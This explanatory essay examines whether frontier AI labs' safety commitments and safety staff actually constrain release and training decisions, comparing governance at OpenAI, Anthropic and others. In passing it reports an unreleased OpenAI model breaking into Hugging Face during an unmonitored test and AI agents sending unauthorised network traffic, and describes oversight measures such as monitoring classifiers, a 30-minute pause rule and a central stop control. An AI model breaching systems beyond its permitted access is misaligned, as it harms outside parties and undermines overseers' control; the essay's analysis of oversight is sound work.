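# Do safety commitments constrain a frontier AI lab when its safety staff lack control?

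## What would it mean for a safety commitment to constrain a company?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish promises about what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, and they employ safety staff to find out whether it is. Executives then decide what to train and sell. Outside critics and some former employees doubt that the promises or the safety staff make much difference to those decisions.

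A safety commitment is a published promise to test, secure, delay or stop work on a model under stated conditions. Safety staff are employees whose main job is to assess or reduce serious harm from the company's models. They test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, study whether it deceives its users, and build filters against misuse.

Most commitments appear in a frontier safety framework, a company policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Twelve companies published frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.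 According to the paper, the core of a good framework is two measurable thresholds, one for danger (such as a score on a test of weapons knowledge) and one for safeguards (such as the share of attacks that the company's filters stop). If a model reaches the danger threshold, the company stops developing or deploying it unless the safeguards meet their threshold.

Companies' published frameworks fall well short of this. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, and most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as large as pausing development. The scores measure only what the companies wrote, and their conduct may be better or worse.

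A commitment can apply to the release decision (whether to give customers or the public access to a model) or to the scaling decision (whether to start, continue or enlarge a training run). A promise about releases doesn't stop the company from continuing to train a model and using it in-house. In its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's report card on nine AI companies, OpenAI said that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment.

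### A minority without control

Safety staff lack control because employees of a frontier lab do not vote on releases, not because they are a small part of the workforce. Even if 60% of a lab's employees worked on safety and all of them thought a model's release should be delayed, the executive in charge could still release it. A single officer with a recognised right to refuse could stop the release even if everyone else at the company opposed her.

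Formal authority is the recognised right to approve, block or reverse a decision. Stelling and colleagues found that the labs' frameworks often don't make clear who holds it.

Anthropic looks like a partial exception, since its employees hold a special class of share. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus in the newsletter thezvi, those shares carry votes on special matters, and employees and founders together can overrule the trust that elects directors to the board. This gives employees a say in the company's governance, but not a vote on whether a given model ships.

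People without formal authority can still have influence, meaning they can change a decision that is not theirs to make. Their influence depends partly on how many of them there are and how scarce their skills are. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argued that the few people able to build frontier models have unusual leverage because a lab that loses them may not recover. He also conceded that there may be no employee who can stop a release alone, and that the companies' leaders control the budgets. His argument concerns scarce technical talent in general. Whether it extends to safety staff depends on how hard it would be for the lab to carry on without them, rather than on how many there are.

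### How many people work on safety?

No reliable public figure exists for the share of staff who work on safety at any single lab. The closest is a pooled estimate from March 2026, reported in Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which also ran in full in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. The labs declined to give Olson numbers, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees.

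The count of 373 used a broad definition. It included people who align models with human values, keep systems secure or try to prevent chatbots from harming users' mental health, as well as bug-bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts. The count may therefore be too high, but it may also be too low, because a search of public profiles misses anyone whose profile is vague or absent. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that it was too low, but again declined to supply a better figure.

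Glass.ai put Anthropic's safety staff at 119, a figure the company said "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risk. Dividing 119 by the headcount of about 5,300 that thezvi took from the prospectus would not give the share of staff working on safety at any one time. The headcount is for 30 September 2026, at least six months after the safety staff were counted, and the company was growing fast.

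The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies directly, using a narrower definition of safety staff than Glass.ai's. It asked about full-time technical staff in teams focused primarily on safety research, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or working out what happens inside a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. The Chinese company Z.ai answered "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety.

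Anthropic defends its silence by saying that safety work runs through all its key teams. The defence is self-serving, but safety staff are hard to count. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety; Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quoted the chief research officer as wanting safety work "integrated with frontier-model development". Suppose a researcher in that merged organisation spends half the week training a model and half testing it. Whether she counts as safety staff depends on how the lab classifies her, so a lab can raise or lower its share of safety staff by changing its organisation chart.

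An alternative to counting staff is to track how a lab allocates its computing power, as Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. One week is a short sample, and the share of compute spent on safety doesn't indicate the share of staff working on it, because training a large model uses far more compute than reading the results of a safety test.

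Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. These figures cover vacancies, not employees, but if hiring follows them, safety staff could become a smaller share of the workforce even while the safety teams grow.

### Four levels of evidence

Suppose a lab promises to hold back a dangerous model and later holds one back. The higher the evidence ranks on the following list, the stronger the case that the promise constrained the lab.

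1. The promise exists.
2. The company acted consistently with it.
3. Acting that way was costly.
4. The company would have acted otherwise without the promise, or without the staff.

A commitment is binding if it makes a company do something costly that it would not otherwise have done. Only the fourth kind of evidence establishes that a commitment has had this effect.

It is easy to check whether a company has made a promise, but harder to check whether its conduct is consistent with it. A company that has promised to "consider" a pause, for example, can hardly break its word. Stelling and colleagues argue that the wording of safety frameworks is often too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. The remaining evidence is largely self-reported. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Google DeepMind described its framework as fully implemented, Anthropic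 and Meta described theirs as substantially implemented, and OpenAI chose "implementation in progress".

Most of the serious argument is about cost. In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a critic by listing costly choices the company had made for safety. The list, relayed by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes very aggressive filtering of biology questions, the delay of a model called Mythos, a clash with the US defence department and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. In the same piece, thezvi accepts that these choices came at substantial cost, but reports Amodei's remark that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each, and adds that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to act. The list is therefore good evidence that the choices were costly, but weak evidence about what Anthropic would have done otherwise.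 Some of the choices also have little to do with safety frameworks. Refusing Chinese customers, for example, is no evidence of whether Anthropic would keep a promise to delay a model.

A commitment can fall short of the fourth level without reflecting badly on the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's founders left OpenAI primarily because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly. If such people would delay a dangerous model anyway, their written promise changes nothing while they are in charge and sincere. It would start to matter if they changed their minds, handed over to someone else, or came under pressure from shareholders.

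Demanding evidence of a sacrifice and a changed decision can miss commitments that work early. Engineers who know that a weak safeguard will block a launch may build a strong one a year ahead, so the launch goes ahead on time. The commitment constrained the company and took engineers' time, but it caused no delay that outsiders could notice. A lab with no visible sacrifices may therefore have an ineffective commitment or a very effective one, and outsiders would need to see its internal plans to tell which.

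### An invented case

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on 1 March. Its framework contains a clear promise that if the model can give serious help with a biological weapon, the lab will not release it until the safeguards pass a set test. The model can give such help, and on 20 February the safety staff report that the safeguards fail the test. The chief executive postpones the launch and announces that the company is putting safety first. Engineers repair the safeguards, which pass on 12 April, and the lab releases the model that day, six weeks late.

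The company does not announce that its infrastructure team warned on 10 February that the servers could not support the launch before 5 April.

The company kept its promise, but doing so cost it at most the week of sales from 5 to 12 April, plus the engineers' time. The servers caused the first 35 days of the 42-day delay. An outsider who had only the announcement would attribute all six weeks of lost sales to safety. If the safeguards had passed on 28 March, safety would not have delayed the launch at all, and the February announcement could have been identical.

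That leaves one week to explain. Would the lab have launched on 5 April, with failing safeguards, if it had never made the promise? It might have waited anyway, for fear of a lawsuit or because a large customer insisted. Removing the promise and the staff one at a time helps separate their effects. Without the promise, the chief executive would still get the report and might still wait. If the staff were gone instead, nobody would run the test properly, the model would go out on 5 April, and the company would break its promise without knowing it. If both guesses are right, the staff changed the outcome, not the wording of the framework.

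Documents from before the decision could show more about why the launch was delayed. Suppose a plan dated 15 February called for a launch on 1 March to a tenth of the customers, which the servers could have handled, and a message on 21 February cancelled it because of the safety report. Server capacity would then not explain the delay, and the report would clearly have changed the plan. To credit the promise as well, we would want to see the executive cite the clause in private, with no audience to impress. Real pauses also tend to have mixed causes, and outsiders seldom get such documents.

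### Why the public evidence is skewed

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions is public because somebody chose to disclose it, and people have reasons for what they disclose.

The public rarely learns when safety staff quietly succeed in changing a company's decision. If a safety researcher persuades a product team to drop a feature that would have made a model easier to misuse, the notes are confidential and the public doesn't find out that the feature was ever considered. Formal test results are only somewhat more visible. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that results from testing before release fall under non-disclosure agreements or need its approval, and that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. Google DeepMind claims the same authority over its own system cards. However, METR, an outside evaluator,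 did publish on a pre-release test of an OpenAI model, and noted that OpenAI's review had not altered METR's conclusions.

Disputes become public more easily than quiet successes do. The OpenAI reorganisation became news when Wired saw an internal memo. Nolan's account of strain inside Anthropic rests on three former employees and two people familiar with the company. Former staff told Olson that they had rarely seen models held back over safety concerns, but people who leave unhappy are more likely to talk to a columnist than people who stay content, and not everyone in a large company would see a model held back. Some disputes also stay private. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and a researcher who raises a concern, is refused and goes back to work leaves as little public evidence as one who succeeds.

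Companies advertise restraint when it suits the audience. Nolan reports that hours before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its president, Daniela Amodei, spoke on stage at Nasdaq about the company's "safety-first" culture. Thezvi reads the prospectus for the same share sale, issued within weeks of her speech, as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

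There is no reason to expect these distortions to cancel out. A public case can show that staff once stopped a launch or failed to, and sometimes how it happened, but counting such cases cannot show how often either occurs.

A partial remedy began the same month. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a lab with access to its internal models, records or staff. Anthropic has said it plans to give such evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Evaluators with that access could find launches that staff quietly stopped and objections that executives quietly overruled. Each lab's publication terms would determine how much of this they could tell the public.

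## Who has the final say on training and releasing a model?

At OpenAI, the chief executive has the final say on releasing a model, unless the board intervenes. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to its chief executive and one other officer. The published frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI make it much harder to tell who decides. Training follows different rules from release, and OpenAI changed its training rules considerably in the second half of 2026.

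The three kinds of formal authority are the power to approve a model, to block it even if colleagues disagree, and to reverse a decision that others have already made. A right to recommend is weaker than any of these. It puts a person's view on record before the decision, but the decision-makers can still reject it.

### From test results to launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's frontier safety framework, covers three kinds of dangerous capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model at "High" significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. A model at "Critical" creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

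A model on its way to customers goes through up to five steps.

1. Staff run automated tests. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the report. The group decides whether the model has reached a threshold, or asks for more evidence, for example from outside experts.
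3. If the model has reached High, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for further tests of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and recommends better ones or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has designated, makes the decision.

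The Safety Advisory Group has more power at the second step than at the fourth. It approves the threat models, which are the company's accounts of how a capability could lead to a catastrophe. It decides whether a doubtful case falls under the framework and whether a model has reached a threshold. Test scores inform the threshold decision but don't determine it. If the group classifies a model as High, the company needs adequate safeguards before launch, which can mean months of work.

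The group can only advise on the release itself. OpenAI said that leadership can make decisions without the group's participation and that the group has no ability to "filibuster". If the group wanted two more weeks to test a filter and the launch was on Friday, leadership could launch anyway. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since advisers who could stall indefinitely would have a veto that nobody had decided to give them. But it also means that an unfinished safety review does not by itself prevent a release.

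OpenAI promises not to deploy a model it rates High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is firmer than the "may consider" wording of many frameworks. However, the chief executive or a designee decides whether the safeguards are sufficient and is responsible for accepting any remaining risk. An executive who overrules the group can therefore maintain that the company has kept its promise.

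The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members, who serve for one year unless leadership reappoints them, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The executive can therefore choose people who give frank advice, or replace them within a year. The group isn't a committee of safety staff, so a researcher may write the Safeguards Report and have no seat when the group discusses it. OpenAI also asks the group to keep the further actions it recommends "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

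OpenAI's board has authority over the chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework does not require that the committee be told of a release decision before it takes effect, so the board may only be able to act after a model is released. It could then order OpenAI to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it could not recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) had already been published.

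Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and any of them can report a suspected violation. An executive who overruled the group would have to expect colleagues to find out. That may well make the executive hesitate, but employees have no right to block the decision.

Changes to the framework follow the same process as releases. The group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The chief executive can therefore amend the framework that is supposed to limit his or her own choices.

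OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law. For the governance of deployments, it refers back to the arrangements just described. The Safety Advisory Group and the heads of preparedness and safety systems are among those who may propose changes to the legal document. Safety leaders therefore have a recognised right to propose a stricter rule, but not to adopt it. OpenAI's lawyers oversee the updates, and material changes then go to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for oversight. The company undertakes to publish these changes and its reasons within 30 days.

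### What OpenAI changed in 2026

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework mainly governs release. OpenAI can also apply it to a model during training if it foresees severe risk before launch, and a model that reaches the High capability threshold needs strong security during development. The strictest rule on training applies at the Critical threshold, where OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It had not specified them when it published version 2, but expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

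In August 2026, before the update was ready, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical in cybersecurity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company called the assessment preliminary and did not classify Astra as Critical. It paused the Astra work that did not meet new, stricter security requirements. Later that month, some training and testing met them, but many other workloads remained paused (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026).

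Only a finding of "Critical", not "cannot rule out Critical", triggers the promised halt, so whoever decides between the two has a good deal of power over training. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group makes that judgement, though leadership can decide without the group.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the change to Astra and to an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A stricter approval rule might not have helped, because people escalate a model for approval only if they suspect it is dangerous.

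Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the plan more mildly, as a wish to "evolve" the framework. Either way, the work was still to be done. The monitoring rules announced with it were more concrete. Automated classifiers watch the model's activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. Likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

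The rule applies to every model at least as capable as an earlier one called Sol, and covers tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which the model uses tools. OpenAI extended it to all use of Astra with tools. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

Under version 2, leadership can go ahead with a release when the Safety Advisory Group is still unsure about it. The 30-minute rule reverses this default. Teams that are still unsure about an alert are supposed to stop the work, without first having to persuade an executive. This seems to me the most important change OpenAI made in 2026 to who gets to decide, though it applies to one activity at a time and doesn't cover release. The rule's strength depends on who may restart the work, because the pause will be short if a research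 manager with a deadline can clear the alert alone.

OpenAI applied a similar default to the security upgrade. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, as saying that researchers could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. Glaese has run the safety department since the July reorganisation. According to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, wanted the merger to give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions.

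Early input from safety staff can achieve more than a late objection, because a team can still redesign an unfinished product. But the merger makes it harder for the safety department to act as a challenge function, meaning people or a body whose job is to question management's risk decisions and who are independent of those who make them. Because Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, she can settle conflicts between them quickly but is not independent of either.

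In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the framework that would codify them.

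Seven weeks later, on 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced. It also divided a model's life into three stages: research in sealed environments, use by OpenAI employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Version 2 already covered some in-house systems, chiefly agents substantially more capable than their predecessors. The new review before internal use applies more generally, at the point where a model gains access to real company systems.

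OpenAI wrote that its determinations at these stages "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Taken literally, "may" is weaker than version 2, under which the group reviews every deployment in scope, but the word could equally be loose drafting in a post for general readers. The description would fit both a research team's review of its own model and a review that an independent officer has to sign.

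The company has also built a central stop control. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the November post, explains that the control can stop further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, without relying on each project's own shutdown mechanism. An engineer with the right to give that instruction would have more formal authority over a training run than the Safety Advisory Group has over a release. If only a senior executive can give it, the control makes the executive's decisions take effect faster but gives no one else more authority.

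None of these measures by itself moves the final release decision away from the chief executive. Whether the rewritten framework does so remains unclear.

### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Stelling and colleagues examined version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Under that version, staff wrote one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. OpenAI had similar reports and acknowledged the parallel with Anthropic's policy. At Anthropic, the reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together made "the ultimate determination". The officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions and making sure that the policy had enough resources.

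On paper, this officer had a named role in the approval itself, which no member of OpenAI's advisory group has. The officer could block a release if the chief executive needed their agreement, but was only a senior adviser if the chief executive could overrule them. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer belonged to the "first line", the people who take risk decisions, or the "second line", the people who advise on and challenge those decisions.

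Other staff had less say in the decision. Internal teams could inform it "in some circumstances", and Anthropic decided when to seek outside feedback. Employees could anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer, and the company committed to creating a way to take complaints about the officer's conduct to the board.

Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, received the decision-makers' reports. Under Anthropic's policy, the trust was to get the deployment decision, the safeguards report and any feedback before the model was released. OpenAI's framework does not promise its overseers such advance notice, but it does contain an express power to reverse decisions, which an overseer would also want. Anthropic's board also approved changes to the policy, after consultation with the trust, so executives could not formally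 amend the rules on their own.

Version 3 replaced this policy in February 2026, so these rights may not all have survived. Stelling and colleagues had closed their assessment by then, but they note that version 3 removed Anthropic's unilateral pause commitments and that Anthropic publicly explained its reasons at length.

That removal weakens the officer's position in decisions about training, even if the officer's job description stayed the same. Under version 2.2, an officer who found the safeguards for a powerful model inadequate could remind the chief executive that Anthropic had promised to pause training of more capable models. Without a unilateral promise, the officer has to argue that pausing is wise, though that argument may still succeed.

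### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability and conditions for halting development among the features that labs' policies share, but only some of the policies name who has the final say.

Google DeepMind's framework used to name its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Stelling and colleagues compared the two texts and found that version 3 replaced all three with an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still meet and have influence, but an outsider can no longer tell from the framework which of them, if any, has to agree.

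Meta's framework describes a leadership team and sets out fairly clear criteria for going ahead, including a commitment to stop development if mitigations fail. Outside experts take part "where relevant". xAI's decision protocol is vague. The company says it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", and its framework gives little detail on who owns the risk.

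The table lists the rights in the published documents. All entries except OpenAI's are based on the analysis by Stelling and colleagues.

| Lab and document | Recommend | Approve | Block | Reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee | Board |
| Anthropic, policy version 2.2 (since replaced) | Internal teams and outside experts, in some cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive; the officer too, if both must agree | Unclear; board and trust receive the reports |
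| Google DeepMind, framework version 3 | Unclear | Unclear; refers to an "appropriate governance function" | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta, 2025 framework | Company leaders; outside experts "where relevant" | Leadership team | Leadership team | Unclear |
| xAI, August 2025 framework | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; the company "may" shut a system down | Unclear |

"Unclear" means that a safety researcher at the company could not point to a published rule and insist that a particular person sign off. Someone may still have the right to decide. A chief executive can normally stop a product launch even if no safety document says so, and a company's directors have general powers over its executives.

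### How the frameworks score on governance

Stelling and colleagues, working at the research organisation SaferAI, gave each of the twelve frameworks a separate score for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who challenges them, and what auditors, boards and the public get to see. Scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic, with a median of 20%. OpenAI scored 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%.

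The twelve companies scored highest on having a defined protocol for go/no-go decisions. Ten scored at least 50%, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each scored 75%. The companies scored much lower on having an executive risk officer who could challenge whoever makes the final decision. The median score was 0%. Only Anthropic scored well, at 75%, and eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored 0%.

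Companies also scored poorly on challenge functions, with none above 50% and seven at 10% or less. OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee, its Safety Advisory Group, but only 50% for challenge. Stelling and colleagues point to leadership's right to act without the group, so a lab can have a clear procedure that still leaves the final decision to the chief executive.

Some companies outside the leading labs have written down stronger arrangements. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has a governance board of two officials responsible for AI, the head of technology risk, and the general counsel. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives the final decision to its board or a risk management committee. NVIDIA's framework mentions risk teams with the authority to intervene. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each governance criterion would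 score 75%, so a lack of ideas doesn't explain the low median.

These examples call for some caution because SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as the study discloses. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The boards of such companies may never have had to delay a valuable model, so their authority may be untested.

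Like the overall scores, the governance scores are based on what companies have written, not on what they do, so Google DeepMind's score may be low partly because its documents are terse, even though it has large internal review bodies. Companies also get credit for having a process, regardless of its quality, so a risk officer who had approved every launch without question would get the same score as one who had stopped several.

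Part of the study is also out of date. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and the researchers scored them again. But Anthropic's 49% is for a policy no longer in force, and OpenAI's 35% predates the 2026 changes. A new assessment could raise or lower either company's score, but it would still need evidence from inside the labs to show whether an officer with the right to refuse had ever used it.

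## How can staff without a vote change a decision?

Safety staff who cannot block a release can still change what executives believe about the risk, make a safer option cheaper, or make it costly to ignore them. They have five main routes:

1. producing the evidence that executives rely on
2. making safeguards cheap enough to adopt
3. persuading colleagues whose work the company needs
4. threatening to leave
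5. informing directors, regulators or the public

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. This measure suits staff without a vote. If a launch went ahead with a better filter because a researcher complained, a count of cancelled launches would miss that change.

### When does management go ahead?

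Suppose management weighs the gain from a release against its costs. It proceeds if

B > pL + K

Here B is the gain from proceeding, p is management's estimate of the chance that the release causes serious harm, L is what the company would lose from that harm, and K is what it would lose by defying staff or breaking a promise. A safety commitment therefore affects the decision by raising K, which it does if customers or employees would punish the company for breaking it. A commitment so vague that nobody can show a breach adds almost nothing to K.

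In an invented example, a lab expects to gain $400m from a release. Management estimates a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would cost the company $100bn, so the expected loss (pL) is $100m. K must exceed the remaining $300m to stop the release.

Suppose 50 safety staff threaten to resign. Management estimates that losing them would cost $2m each, or $100m in all, and goes ahead with the release. If 20 core researchers made the same threat, at $20m each, the cost would be $400m and management would stop. If instead nobody made a threat, but the safety staff ran a test that convinced management that the chance of disaster was 0.5%, the expected loss would be $500m and management would stop the release, even though K would be zero.

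| Invented case | p | pL | K | pL + K | Release, if B is $400m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No objection | 0.1% | $100m | $0 | $100m | Goes ahead |
| 50 safety staff would leave | 0.1% | $100m | $100m | $200m | Goes ahead |
| 20 core researchers would leave | 0.1% | $100m | $400m | $500m | Stops |
| New evidence of danger | 0.5% | $500m | $0 | $500m | Stops |
| Weaker evidence, and 50 safety staff would leave | 0.35% | $350m | $100m | $450m | Stops |

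In the last case, neither the evidence nor the threat would have been enough alone. With these numbers, raising p by a tenth of a percentage point has the same effect as the threat of losing all 50 safety staff. That depends heavily on L. If a disaster would cost the company only $10bn, evidence alone would have to raise p above 4% to stop the release.

The model's most serious omission is harm to outsiders that the company does not bear. Suppose the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, but the company would be bankrupt after losing the first $100bn. At a 0.1% chance, the expected damage to everyone is $1bn, two and a half times the gain from the release, and management still goes ahead. (The model also leaves out benefits to outsiders that the company can't charge for, which could make management too cautious.)

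Management can also delay or narrow a release instead of cancelling it. If a six-week delay would cost $40m and let engineers remove the risk, waiting is worth it even with K at zero, because it avoids an expected loss of $100m. Staff may therefore need far less leverage to get a delay or a narrower release than to get a cancellation.

The example assumes that staff would certainly carry out their threats. If management thinks there is only a 50% chance that the 20 researchers would leave, the expected cost of losing them is $200m and the release proceeds. Employees can also push for a release, since engineers who have spent a year on a model may leave if it never ships. OpenAI's staff showed how strong such pressure can be in 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, staff backed him, and he returned.

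Few executives would do this calculation. An executive who wants the launch may underestimate p, and another may refuse any appreciable risk of mass deaths, whatever the gain.

### Producing the evidence

Executives at a large lab rarely test a model themselves. Safety staff choose which harms to look for, design the tests, decide how hard to push the model and write up the results. If staff and management agree beforehand what result would count as dangerous, a bad result is harder to explain away. The report has to reach the decision-maker before the company commits to a release date. Executives need not share the staff's values for this to work, since even one who cares only about profit wants to avoid a $100bn loss.

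Some of the best evidence on how staff without a vote can change a decision comes from people who work on AI ethics at technology companies. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who did this work or had recently done it. Many dealt with fairness or harmful content rather than catastrophic risk, and the study relies on their own accounts. But like safety staff at a frontier lab, they studied products that other people controlled.

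Staff without a vote had much more say over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. This is because a fix may force the product team to drop a feature or lose a month, while measurement doesn't disrupt anyone's plans. One scientist was called in before a major launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

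Part of the difficulty was that product teams put precise numbers on gains. Staff who warn about a harm that may never happen have to compete with a forecast that a feature will contribute 20% to the quarter's main target. Some staff also lacked the access they needed to produce good evidence. One team had to write its own scripts to collect data from the product because the product team hadn't provided a way to test the version customers used.

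Many interviewees did not want to make the final decision. They thought their job was to supply accurate analysis, and that product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. An overruled warning is therefore not always a defeat for the person who gave it.

A company can also have evidence without anyone there understanding what it means. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Even a safety researcher who attended every meeting could not have used that evidence before the audit. Pay can also discourage staff from challenging a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going through, but safety staff who own shares in their lab gain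 when a launch succeeds.

### Making safeguards cheap

Staff can also make the launch safer without opposing it. In the invented example, a filter that halved the chance of disaster, from 0.1% to 0.05%, would save the company $50m in expected losses. Management should accept the filter if it costs $30m and refuse it if it costs $60m. If engineers can cut the cost from $60m to $30m, they change the decision without changing anyone's mind about the risk.

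The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed first built a tool for one product, showed that it worked, and then put it into the software that every team already used. Engineers comparing two versions of a product would then see fairness scores next to the business figures without having to ask for them. Release reviews were voluntary at first, with staff asking teams to take part, and became compulsory once leaders backed them.

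Staff recommendations fail when the danger comes from the feature the company most wants to sell. In one case, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product to prevent misuse. The product team saw the ability to handle these as a selling point and kept it, though it accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

An easy fix can also displace a better one. One interviewee expected product teams to choose a "band-aid" nine times out of ten when responsible-AI staff were not involved. For instance, a company-wide list of blocked words was added before public demonstrations and broke other systems. Such a fix lets a company say it has acted while the underlying fault remains.

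### Ten people on the inside

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the safety research organisation Redwood Research is fairly hopeful about what a handful of employees could achieve at a company that barely cared about their work. Shlegeris describes four situations. A developer might be careful enough to show that its risks are very low. It might be reasonable but in a great hurry. It might be hurried and unreasonable, with little skill at safety and little interest in it. Or it might be fighting a war for survival, and care no more about losing control of its AI than about losing the war.

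His ten people work for a hurried, unreasonable developer and worry about misalignment, the possibility that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The company claims to care about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously. However, like many start-ups, it lets employees work on projects they think are worthwhile. The ten can put safety measures in place, research how to build models that people could safely rely on, and gather evidence of danger to build support.

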